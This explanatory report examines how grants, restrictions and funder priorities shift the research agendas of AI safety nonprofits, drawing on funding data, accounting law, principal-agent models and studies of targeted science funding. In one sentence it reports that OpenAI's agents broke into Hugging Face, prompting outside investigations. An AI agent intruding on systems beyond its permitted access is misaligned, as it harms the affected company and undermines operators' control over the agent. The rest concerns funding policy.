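# How grants change the research agendas of AI safety nonprofits, and the policy of taking grants only for planned work

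## Grants, contracts and research agendas

An AI safety nonprofit is a charity that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Most of these groups have little to sell and depend on grants. Funders usually attach a purpose to a grant, and it may differ from what the group's own researchers would have chosen, so after a few grants an organisation can drift away from the work it thinks most important. One policy for preventing this is the agenda-only rule, under which an organisation accepts a grant only for work already on its research agenda, its own ranked list of the work it thinks most worth doing. The agenda must be written before anyone offers the grant, because a list written afterwards does little to show that the organisation had already planned the work.

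AI safety nonprofits do varied work. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, combines research with advocacy and support for other researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, first worked on designing safe AI and now prioritises governance and public communication. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, lists seven more research organisations, many of which also run long fellowships or visitor programmes.

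### Who pays

Foundations and the advisers of wealthy donors supply most of the money. Some donors give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Governments, individuals and AI companies also pay for some of the work. Most of the figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are best guesses from public information, and Manifund is itself a funder.

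- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder by far; it gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million in 2026, but AI safety groups have no way to apply.
- Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and directed about $60 million in 2025.
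- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its causes and finds most of its grantees itself.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from major AI companies or their employees.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz; its main round that year recommended $63 million across 115 grants.
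- Lightcone Commons runs a similar process for several donors and expects its first round to grant about $45 million.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds mostly academics and gave AI safety $10 million in 2025.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.
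- The MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* programme pays for work on evaluating, auditing and governing AI.
- BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund make smaller grants, often to individuals and new projects.

Small donors give little of this total. One of Longview's pooled funds, which is now closing, took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Rich individuals could give far more. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion, but nobody knows yet how much will go to AI safety. Companies and governments also make direct grants, some of them small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy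 ideas on AI's economic effects, and UK seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting societal systems.

AI safety funding is concentrated, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on AI valuations. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a work on detecting loss of control over AI, raises a more immediate worry for a nonprofit's director, which is that grantees answer to their funders' priorities, and funders can change these faster than voters can change a government.

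### From general support to contracts

How much a payer's priorities affect a nonprofit's research depends on the form the money takes. The table lists these forms from least to most directed by the payer, with the usual terms for each, which a written agreement can change.

| Form of money | Who chooses the topic | Who owns the result | If plans change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit moves the money to its other charitable work |
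| Restricted grant | The nonprofit proposes and the funder agrees, or the funder names the purpose | The nonprofit, sometimes with a duty to publish | The nonprofit asks for consent or returns what it has not spent |
| Answer to a request for proposals | The funder lists topics; the nonprofit picks one and designs the project | Usually the nonprofit | The terms of the resulting grant apply |
| Work-for-hire grant | The funder | The nonprofit, unless the agreement transfers ownership | The funder decides whether to accept something else or stop paying |
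| Contract | The client, within what the nonprofit agrees to do | Often the client, through a written transfer | Both sides agree to amend it, or the nonprofit still owes the work |

General support, also called unrestricted funding, is a grant that the recipient may spend on any part of its charitable work. Coefficient Giving made BlueDot Impact a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million in 2025. Nonprofits would like more of these grants than they get. Inside Philanthropy's *How Restricted Project Grants Distort the Missions of Nonprofits* cites a Center for Effective Philanthropy finding that, in the decade before the pandemic, only about 12% of foundations gave grants that were both unrestricted and longer than a year. The length matters because a funder who dislikes how the recipient spent the money can decline to renew the grant. Gary Bass, who founded the nonprofit OMB Watch,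 told the magazine that conservative foundations give general support for a year or two at a time and move on if a group disappoints them.

A restricted grant may be spent only on a stated project or purpose. The purpose can be as broad as "interpretability research" (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) or very narrow. One nonprofit in the same article received a generous grant that it could spend only on holding an annual conference for ten consecutive years. Restrictions can also cover how grantees handle the work. Foresight's 2026 call for AI projects, which typically offered grants of $30,000 to $100,000, required grantees to make all funded work open-source and capped overhead at 10%.

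A request for proposals is a funder's public call that names the topics it wants to pay for. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research shows how strongly a funder can steer applicants this way. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months and named 21 research areas. It starred the eight it favoured and marked three others, including new approaches to aligning superintelligence, for which it would set a high bar. It asked applicants with more than one idea to avoid the marked topics and ideally choose a starred one. Coefficient said that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators already knew and was not meant as a ranking of the objectively most important work.

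Nonprofits can sometimes get general support through such a call, though. The same call offered both money for single projects of six months to two years and general support for existing research nonprofits. A director who dismisses every request for proposals as directed money would miss this opportunity.

In a work-for-hire grant, the funder specifies the work and pays for its delivery. A staff member at an environmental nonprofit described the experience to Inside Philanthropy as "do this report, do this project." The term "work-for-hire" is informal and rarely appears in the grant letters themselves.

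Under a contract, the nonprofit sells a service. In commissioned research, a client pays for the research under a contract and receives the result. For example, an AI company might pay a nonprofit to test an unreleased model and report privately. The contract's terms determine matters such as whether the nonprofit may publish.

### What the law and the accounts separate

"Work-for-hire grant" sounds like a legal category because US copyright law has a similar term, "work made for hire". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* explains that the legal author of such a work is the party that hired or commissioned the person who made it. A work qualifies if an employee creates it as part of the job. A specially commissioned work also qualifies if it falls into one of nine categories (translations, compilations, tests, atlases and so on) and all parties sign a written agreement that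 expressly calls it a work made for hire.

For a research nonprofit, the employee rule matters more. When its salaried staff write a report, the nonprofit is normally the author and first owner, whoever paid for the project. A foundation does not become the owner by specifying the report in great detail. A client who commissions an ordinary stand-alone report does not own it either, because such reports are not among the nine categories. To own the copyright, the client needs a written transfer. An evaluation dataset might qualify as a compilation, but only with the signed agreement. So work done under a work-for-hire grant is usually not a "work made for hire" that belongs to the funder.

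US accounting rules make a different distinction, between contributions and exchanges. Nonprofits used to account for similar grants in different ways, and in June 2018 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets the rules, issued a clarification. KPMG's *FASB clarifies how not-for-profits and others account for grants and similar transactions* (2018) sets out the steps. The accountant first checks whether the payer directly receives something worth about as much as the payment ("commensurate value"). If so, the payment is an exchange and is treated much like a sale. If not, it is normally a contribution. Neither a benefit to the general public nor the payer's satisfaction at advancing its own mission counts as value to the payer.

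KPMG gives the example of a university with a three-year grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for diabetes research. The university keeps the rights to its findings, may claim only certain expenses and forfeits any money left unspent after three years. Under the older reading, it could treat the grant as an exchange, on the view that the government received value through the benefit to society, but under the clarified rule the grant is a contribution.

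A grant is conditional if the recipient must clear some barrier before it is entitled to the money, and the funder can take the money back or refuse to pay if the recipient fails. The recipient might have to deliver a number of units, secure a matching gift from someone else, or keep to tight limits on how it carries out the work. A restriction only limits what the money can be used for. When plans change, a nonprofit with a restricted but unconditional grant has the money and must find a way to use it for the stated purpose, while one with a conditional grant may have hired people in expectation of income that never arrives.

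Whether a payment is classed as an exchange or a contribution doesn't show who chose the research topic. Suppose a nonprofit tests the same AI model twice. The first time, the model's developer pays a market price for a private report, so the payment is an exchange. The second time, a foundation names the model, specifies the tests and has the nonprofit publish the results. That payment is probably a contribution, even though the foundation directed the work at least as closely as the developer did. A director who wants to know whether money is influencing the organisation's research has to look at its agenda, because the accounts won't show it.

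### Agenda distortion and its lookalikes

Agenda distortion is a change in what an organisation works on that is caused by the availability of money rather than by a change in its view of what matters. The former executive director of a progressive startup described an example to Inside Philanthropy. A funder offered his organisation hundreds of thousands of dollars on condition that it spend the money promoting the implementation of one federal law. The organisation started a whole programme, which he said "we absolutely would not have done" without the grant. He does not regret it and thinks the programme was good for the organisation, though he wonders what the same sum would have done without restrictions. Agenda distortion can therefore have good or bad results, since the term describes only the cause of the change. The more common, milder complaint is that many project grants together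 muddle an organisation's mission without redirecting it.

A funder can also change a group's agenda by persuading it, which can look the same from outside. Funders see many proposals and sometimes know things that a research group does not. In its 2025 call, Coefficient gave reasons for its topics, including that interpretability methods had seldom outperformed methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a research director reads this, checks it against the literature and gives practical tests of interpretability a higher priority. If she would keep that priority even after Coefficient turned her down, the argument persuaded her; otherwise, she changed it for the money. Her application is poor evidence of which happened, because Coefficient warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its motivations. An agenda dated before the call is slightly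 better evidence, because it shows that her priorities changed, though not why.

Growth happens when new money lets an organisation start projects further down its own list of priorities without taking staff from higher-ranked work. Displacement is the staff time that a funded project takes from that higher-ranked work. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the result as a significant expansion of its research and field-building. If the new projects were already on FAR.AI's agenda and new staff carry them out, the change in its mix of work is not a problem. The announcement alone cannot establish that, since a new project usually needs some attention from people who were already busy. Displacement is easy to miss when a budget covers only researchers and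 computing, because a project's full cost also includes management, administration and the time spent applying and reporting.

Funder selection is a change in a field's mix of work that arises because funders choose which organisations survive. It can happen without any organisation changing its plans. Bass recalled that several nonprofits once worked on the public's right to know about toxic chemicals, until the foundations "shifted gears to something else" and nearly every group except OMB Watch dropped out for lack of money to pay staff. His account does not separate groups that closed, which are a case of funder selection, from groups that stayed open by taking up another subject, whose agendas were distorted.

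The same process can operate when organisations are founded. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call that opened in September 2026, invites founders to start new AI safety organisations and lists initiatives the funder would like to see. A group founded to pursue one of those initiatives has no earlier agenda for the money to distort. Researchers could interview every such founder and find nobody who had changed a plan to please a funder, even if the funder had largely chosen the field's mix of work.

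## How a grant changes what an organisation works on

Funders seldom need to order a nonprofit to change its plans. Tremblay-Boire (2014) consulted 52 randomly selected Canadian charities for a draft paper, *Change Can Be Good*. Fifteen said a funder had pressed them to take up new work or alter existing work, and only three of those complied. Others said they had negotiated or refused, though Tremblay-Boire admits that some may have wanted to please the researcher or protect their organisation. Even accurate answers would not reveal charities that had designed their applications around a funder's preferences, because the funder never had to demand anything. Most of the mechanisms below also work without a demand from the funder.

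### Why nonprofits accommodate funders

The usual explanation for how a grant changes an organisation's work is resource dependence theory. It holds that an organisation needs things that others control, which gives those others power over it. Pfeffer and Salancik developed the theory for organisations of every kind in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They built on the work of the sociologist Richard Emerson, who in 1962 equated B's power over A with A's dependence on B.

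*Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, a set of lecture notes by Jaquette, lists three factors that determine how dependent an organisation is. The first is the importance of the resource, which depends partly on its quantity and partly on whether the organisation could carry on without it. A grant that covers 5% of a budget can be critical if it pays for the computing that every experiment needs. The second is the provider's discretion. Every organisation needs electricity, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it, while a foundation can turn down any applicant. The third is the lack of alternatives. All three factors make most AI safety nonprofits dependent, because they rely on grants, funders may decline to renew, and there are few large funders.

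Funders can also depend on nonprofits. A foundation with a billion dollars to allocate needs groups that can do the work, and a nonprofit with rare expertise can bargain. Tremblay-Boire cites research in which nonprofits under government contracts used their expertise to shape the government's objectives and performance measures.

Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, reviewed tests of the theory and judged it well confirmed. In one test, Israeli managers whose companies sold more of their output to the state were more willing to meet the state's hypothetical demands. Another, a survey of over 80 nonprofits and 73 state organisations, found that providers of more important resources had more influence. These findings are correlations based largely on what people told researchers. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, add that Pfeffer and Salancik tested their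 claims about mergers and shared directors on data for whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for single firms. The theory is a good reason to expect funders to have influence, but we can't use it to estimate how much a particular grant will move a research group.

A nonprofit could respond by finding more funders. Tremblay-Boire expects this to reduce "programmatic drift", in which a nonprofit adopts programmes outside its mission to survive, but to increase "administrative drift", in which fundraising and administration displace its programmes. Each new funder requires its own forms and reports, and 15 of the Canadian charities collected separate information just for funders. Agenda distortion can also happen without programmatic drift. An AI safety group that drops its best project for a mediocre one, also on AI safety, has stayed within its mission, so a study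 of mission drift would not count the change.

### From the first idea to the next grant

Grants start to change what an organisation works on before anyone writes a proposal. Suppose a research director has ten ideas, knows that funders are paying for three of them, and asks her staff to develop those three. A year later the other seven look weaker, partly because nobody has worked on them. In Nieman Lab's *Foundation grants have strings attached* (2020), a journalist at a nonprofit newsroom says that to be sure of keeping foundation money, "I would have to reinvent this place every year or so."

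A group can describe the same experiments as interpretability for one funder and as auditing for another, and this does no harm if the experiments stay the same. It becomes a problem when the group changes its tasks to match the description. Suppose a group wants to know why a model behaves differently when it detects a test, but the funder wants benchmarks, so the group proposes one. Once the funder agrees, the group must deliver the benchmark and can work on its original question only in whatever time is left. Performance measures can have the same effect. Tremblay-Boire describes a case in which nonprofits had to develop affordable housing to score well with their funder, although one grantee argued that minor home repairs would do more for its neighbourhood.

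After winning a grant, a nonprofit needs people to do the funded work. Hiring takes months, and the proposal may have won because it named senior researchers, so the nonprofit moves people from its core work (the projects at the top of its research agenda). Miles Rapoport, a former elected official who has also led nonprofits, described the result to Inside Philanthropy as an opportunity cost. He said organisations get "tied up" in the foundation's agenda and cannot do what they want on an issue.

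Many grants also pay less than the full cost of a project. If a project has $300,000 of direct costs and uses $75,000 of management and administration, a funder that caps overhead at 10% of direct costs pays only $30,000 of that $75,000. The nonprofit must find the other $45,000 from general support and other funds it can spend as it likes. Donors who gave that money for the organisation's own priorities end up subsidising a foundation's project. Some nonprofits refuse such terms. The leader of a public health group told Inside Philanthropy that it turned down a very large grant because the money was still too little to do the proposed study properly. Rapoport has also seen cash-strapped groups spend project grants on general expenses, after which they may be unable to deliver the project.

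Hiring makes the change last longer. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders control organisations mainly through the choice of executives. In Nienhüser's account of the theory, units that bring in critical resources gain power inside the organisation, and people with power tend to promote others with similar backgrounds. Something similar could happen at a research nonprofit that hires four evaluation specialists for a grant. They join the meetings that set next year's agenda, and they may sincerely think evaluations matter most. If they persuade their colleagues, the organisation's view has changed along with its work, so the result no longer fits the definition of agenda distortion, even though it is still a consequence of which grant the nonprofit happened to win.

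Those four people also need salaries after the grant ends, which makes renewal more urgent. To get a renewal, a group may extend a project that its researchers would otherwise stop, or agree to a change that it would have resisted in the first year. Nienhüser notes that compliance can invite further demands, because others take it as a sign that pressure will work again. Priorities can also change when the money stops. In interviews reported by Nieman Lab, one journalist said that a grant-funded audience platform was still in the newsroom but no longer seemed a priority.

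Finally, a grantee has reason to prefer results that a funder can recognise before the grant runs out. An employee of an environmental nonprofit complained to Inside Philanthropy that progressive foundations too often look for short-term results, although policy change is "usually a decades-long process". In AI safety research, a benchmark or a paper is easy to report. Finding out over two years that a promising approach cannot work may be more valuable, but is harder for a programme officer to judge.

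Each mechanism should leave traces in an organisation's records, although most of the traces have an innocent explanation as well.

| Mechanism | What would show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics for the application | High-ranked ideas for which nobody has written a proposal | The ideas were not ready |
| Reshaping a project | The proposal promises different tasks from the earlier internal plan | Discussion with the funder improved the design |
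| Displacement | Core projects slip after the grant starts, and timesheets show their staff on the new project | The core projects ran into technical trouble |
| Paying less than full cost | A growing share of general support goes to topping up restricted grants | The nonprofit ranks those projects highly |
| Hiring for the funded topic | Few staff have the skills for the top-ranked work | The agenda changed first, for good reasons |
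| Seeking renewal | A project continues after its own researchers lose interest | Early results justified more work |
| Preferring recognisable results | Slow projects disappear from the plan, and outputs cluster before reports are due | The short projects were better bets |

### Why measurable work crowds out the rest

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show how rewarding visible results can make work worse, even when those results are valuable. In their model, a principal pays an agent who divides attention among several tasks. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

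A simple version fits a research group. Let t₁ be the time it spends on measurable work, such as papers and benchmarks. Let t₂ be the time it spends on work that the funder cannot measure, such as checking whether a whole line of research rests on a mistake. The funder pays a fixed sum *b* plus a reward *a* for each unit of measured output. If each month of measurable work produces one unit on average, the group's expected payoff is

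*b* + *a*t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the cost to the group of its total effort. Moving a month from t₂ to t₁ leaves the total, and so the cost, unchanged, but it raises the payment by *a*. If *a* is above zero, the group gains from every such move and ends up with t₂ = 0. Even a tiny reward is enough.

Now suppose that the measurable work has no value without the other kind, and let the value to the funder be t₁ × t₂. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so they will do some work without extra reward. Say the group will do ten months. If *a* is zero, the group does not mind how it divides the ten months and will follow the funder's wishes. The best division is five and five, which gives a value of 25. With any positive reward the group does only measurable work, and with a negative reward it does none. The value is zero in both cases, so the funder does best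 to pay a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any case in which both tasks are valuable and the measured one is worth nothing without the other.

The result softens when the tasks do not compete so completely for time. If the group does some of both, the best reward is positive only when

B₁ > B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ is the value to the funder of a little more measurable work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasurable work. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which extra unmeasurable work raises the cost of further unmeasurable work. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive, and the case for rewarding measurable work gets weaker as unmeasurable work becomes more valuable. But if building a benchmark also teaches researchers things that help their conceptual work, C₁₂ can be negative, and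 the funder should reward the benchmark.

Few grants pay per paper, but the prospect of renewal can have the same effect if results that the funder recognises make renewal more likely. A one-year general support grant can therefore create the same pressure as a reward for output, even though it is a fixed sum with no project attached.

The model probably overstates the effect on researchers. Its agent has no preference between the tasks, so a tiny reward for one is enough to draw all of the agent's effort to it. A researcher who believes in a slow project will give up some funding to continue it, so a partial shift is more likely. The simple version of the model also leaves out a good reason for funders to look at results, which is to learn which groups do good work.

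Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that rewards for the easily measured tasks do not draw effort from the others. They further conclude that an employer should restrict outside activities most tightly when performance in its own work is hardest to measure. If an outside project is like an outside activity, a director whose core research is hard to measure has the most to gain from limits such as the agenda-only rule.

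### What displacement costs

Whether a grant for lower-ranked work is worth taking depends heavily on who does the work. Suppose a nonprofit rates the usefulness of a researcher-year, in arbitrary units, at 10 for its core work and 4 for a project that a funder would support. The funder offers $900,000 for four researcher-years of the project.

The full cost of a researcher-year is $250,000, so the project costs $1,000,000 and the nonprofit must find the remaining $100,000. That $100,000 would have paid for 0.4 years of core work, worth 4. Managing the project also takes half a year of core researchers' time, worth 5. The full cost includes the project manager's pay, but the lost core work counts separately because the pay does not create more senior researcher time.

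If new hires do all the research, the funded work is worth 4 × 4 = 16 and the net gain is 16 − 4 − 5 = +7. If the nonprofit moves three core researchers onto the project for the year, it also loses 30 units of core work, and the net result is −23. The nonprofit breaks even if core researchers spend a total of 0.7 years on the project, which is less than a fifth of the project's labour.

The −23 leaves out the $750,000 that the nonprofit saves because the grant now pays three of its existing staff. If that money can immediately buy three years of equally good core work, the loss of 30 disappears and the result is +7 again.

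| Who does the project | Funded work | Shortfall and management | Core work lost | Core work replaced | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four new hires | +16 | −9 | 0 | 0 | +7 |
| Three core researchers and one new hire, with no replacements | +16 | −9 | −30 | 0 | −23 |
| The same, with equally good replacements at once | +16 | −9 | −30 | +30 | +7 |
| The same, with replacements after four months | +16 | −9 | −30 | +20 | −3 |

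The effect of the grant therefore depends on whether the organisation is short of money or of people. A group with many excellent candidates and no budget can move its staff around freely, but one that has had a senior post open for a year should treat the three researchers as close to irreplaceable. Between these extremes, the grant breaks even if each replacement produces about 7.7 units a year, compared with 10 for each original researcher. A four-month delay in hiring brings the result for the year to −3 but leaves the nonprofit with $250,000 to spend later.

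The money freed from salaries helps only if the nonprofit can spend it on core work. It may not be able to if another restricted grant was paying the three researchers.

The result depends on the valuations as much as on the staffing. With new hires, the grant would just break even if a year of the funded project were worth 2.25. If the funder's valuation of 10 a year is right and the nonprofit's is wrong, the grant comes out at +1 even when three core researchers move to the project and nobody replaces them.

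### "They applied for it"

A sceptic can reply that nobody made these organisations take the money. Nieman Lab makes this argument about journalists who complained about foundation grants. Their newsrooms presumably chose to apply, and grants tend to spell out what each side expects, so it seems odd to call the agreed work interference. Nieman Lab adds that some of the complaints look like ordinary disagreements between reporters and their managers.

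The reply is a good answer to the charge that funders coerce their grantees, because nonprofits can say no, as the public health group did. It also puts some responsibility on directors, who may agree to things their researchers would not have chosen. But an organisation's consent to a grant shows only that it preferred the grant to its alternatives at the time, one of which may have been closing. Tremblay-Boire argues that competition narrows the alternatives further, because new entrants often arrive with programmes already tailored to funders and established groups feel they must follow.

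Consenting to each grant also does not prevent cumulative drift, because each grant changes the organisation's situation when it considers the next. Take the nonprofit in the example, which uses only new hires and gains 7 in the first year. When the grant ends, it has four people it cannot otherwise pay. Suppose the disruption from laying them off would be a loss of 6. The funder offers to renew for a year, but on a topic where a researcher-year is worth only 2. The renewal is worth 8 − 4 − 5 = −1, which is better than −6, so the director accepts, and does so again on the same terms a year later. The funder then stops renewing, and the layoffs happen anyway. Each choice was the better one over the next year alone, but the total is 7 − 1 − 1 − 6 = −1. The organisation would have done better to refuse the first grant, and better still to stop after one year, for a total of +1.

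Many small grants can have a similar effect without any layoffs. In *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities. Here's a Solution*, Brest and Harvey describe Clasp, a nonprofit that helps countries draft energy-efficiency standards for appliances. They think its best strategy would be to work on the products that use the most energy, in the largest countries whose governments welcome its help. But each foundation wants to fund a particular country, product or timetable, and Clasp has ended up with some 50 separate projects. All of them may fit its mission, but its chief executive, Christine Egan, sees important opportunities that it has missed because of funders' restrictions. Brest and Harvey don't object to funders having plans in general, since they advocate strategic philanthropy, in which donors pursue definite goals of their own. They credit Clasp with saving tens of billions of dollars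 and avoiding hundreds of millions of tons of carbon, but it could probably have done more with fewer restrictions.

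## How far money moves researchers

Clasp's 50 projects are a striking case, but a director weighing a grant needs to know how much a grant usually changes what researchers study. The best measurements come from university science, where funders keep records of who applied and anyone can compare a researcher's papers from before and after a grant. For nonprofits, the evidence is mostly interviews.

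### The price of a new topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to make biomedical scientists change topic. The NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists propose their own ideas, and requests for applications, each of which sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Myers looked at roughly 140,000 scientists who could have answered these requests. Across 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a request, the scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800.

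To find out how far each scientist would have had to move, Myers used an algorithm that scores the similarity of two biomedical texts, *a* and *b*:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

The score for texts *a* and *b* is the sum of λ(j, a) × λ(j, b) / f(j) over all topics *j*, where λ(j, x) is larger when text *x* mentions topic *j* more often, and f(j) is how common the topic is across all texts. Other things being equal, a topic that is a hundred times rarer counts a hundred times as much, so two papers on the same obscure virus score far higher than two papers that both mention cancer. Myers compared each call with each scientist's earlier papers. Since applicants rarely propose exactly what a call describes, he then used their actual proposals to predict how far everyone else would have had to move.

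Scientists are more likely to apply for a grant if it offers more money or if the call is closer to their work, so we can estimate how much extra money would make up for a call being further away. Suppose that being one step closer to a call adds 12 applicants per 10,000 scientists, and an extra $500,000 adds four. A scientist who is one step further away then needs an extra $1.5 million to be equally likely to apply. In Myers's data, after allowing for how many rivals each scientist expected, a typical difference in closeness (one standard deviation) changed the chance of applying roughly three to six times as much as a typical difference in money.

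Myers concluded that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes about four times the usual funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change of direction "a qualitatively small difference". Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an unusually close next project, while an average one would be something like testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The scientist would want the fourfold increase to take the average project instead of the close one, although an outsider might think all three projects were similar.

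Larger changes in research direction cost more. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million before making a 30% change, a common size in his data. The average grant in one of his comparisons was worth about $1.9 million over its lifetime, including overheads. The NIH also pays far less than the full price. Its targeted grants were only about 8% larger than open grants in the same research area and year, and they mostly attract applicants whose work was already close to the topic. This pattern is steep. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

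If changing topics is so expensive and funders offer so little for it, few researchers will go far for a grant, which a director could find reassuring. But the price is also an estimate of what a scientist loses by changing topics. Some of the loss is equipment, since single instruments in these laboratories often cost more than $100,000, and some is expertise and interest in the work. Scientists in Myers's data could usually avoid the loss by ignoring the call for proposals and entering an open competition. A researcher whose only salary offer is for a distant topic has to bear the loss herself, and the grant will probably not make up for it.

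Data on doctoral students give a rough idea of how large such losses can be. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that students who changed discipline for their PhD were 12.9 percentage points less likely to graduate than those who didn't, and their publications were no better on average. These students chose to switch and may have differed from the others in ways that also affected graduation, so switching itself may have lowered their chance of graduating by less than 12.9 points.

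The main weakness of Myers's price is that it may reflect more than distance. NIH staff told him they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used them to open up neglected fields. Scientists may have been avoiding some of those topics because they were difficult or dull. If so, part of the $4 million compensates scientists for working on an unattractive topic, and it would take less money to move them to an exciting topic that was equally distant.

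### What lasts after the grant

Myers also used 4,949 applications to check whether winning a targeted grant changed what scientists went on to publish. Winners are normally better scientists than losers, which would bias a simple comparison. But at the NIH, review panels organised by field score the applications, while institutes organised mostly by disease fund them. One of two equally good applications can therefore win and the other lose because their institutes have different budgets. Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

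Myers finds that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for what the calls cost. So a funder can get good work on its chosen topic without changing anyone's long-term direction.

British data show a similar return to old interests. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (2024), Madsen and Nielsen studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched scientists who had won grants on themes set by the funding agency with similar scientists who had proposed their own aims, and used citations to sort each person's papers into topics. Those with thematic grants changed their interests more during the grant. After the grants ended, both groups tended to move back towards their earlier topics. The matching can only account for recorded differences, though, and scientists who were already inclined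 to change topics may have been more likely to apply for thematic grants.

In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), Mancuso and Broström measured how closely scientists' research matched the targeted calls of the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, before and after each call. Applicants moved towards the topic more than comparable scientists who had not applied, but rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as funded ones.

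The scientists may have applied because they were already heading towards the topic, in which case the call changed nothing. Or writing an application may have changed their plans, by giving them new ideas and collaborators that they kept after the rejection. Mancuso and Broström admit that they cannot fully separate the two explanations. In either case, the foundation's money did not cause the average winner's shift. A researcher who keeps a new priority after a funder turns her down passes the test for persuasion described earlier, though some of the rejected Swedes may have taken the same idea to another funder.

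Myers did find a temporary difference between winners and losers. His result is stronger evidence about the effect of winning itself, because accidents of budgeting helped decide who won. The Swedish result is more useful as a warning about how to read other studies, because anyone who followed only the successful applicants would have seen them move towards the call's topic and concluded that the grant was the cause.

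*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* (Brady, Traag and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger comparison. The team collected data on over 10,000 targeted grants and over 80,000 others from funders in Switzerland, Norway and Denmark, and planned to compare how each recipient's topics changed after the award. Their early finding was a "close alignment" between targeted funding and what recipients publish. This could be because the grants changed what recipients worked on, or because funders picked scientists already working on those topics. The planned comparison is a better test of whether the grants changed recipients' topics, but the team had not yet reported its results.

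Funders also have less control after the award than a grant letter might suggest. *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn's study of interviews with 21 biomedical researchers in several countries, found that projects commonly changed course between the grant and the publication. Failures and chance discoveries caused some of the changes, and employers caused others, as when institutions moved malaria researchers onto COVID-19. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can only reach a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Several could change direction because their funding gave them some protected space. Twenty-one interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, but they are a reason to doubt studies that judge what a grant paid for by reading the proposal.

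### What scientists do with freedom

These studies all test whether a funder can pull researchers towards a topic. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) instead examines what researchers do when funders give them more freedom, by comparing accomplished life scientists under two funding systems. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large medical charity, appoints people rather than paying for projects. Its investigators have renewable five-year appointments, are free to change direction and can keep their positions after an early failure. Scientists who depend on NIH grants have shorter funding cycles, agree their aims in advance and find renewal hard after a project fails.

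Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the NIH-funded scientists whose records most resembled those of the HHMI group, then looked at how each person's output changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI investigators also used more keywords that were new to their own work and had more flops, which fits the idea that they were taking larger risks.

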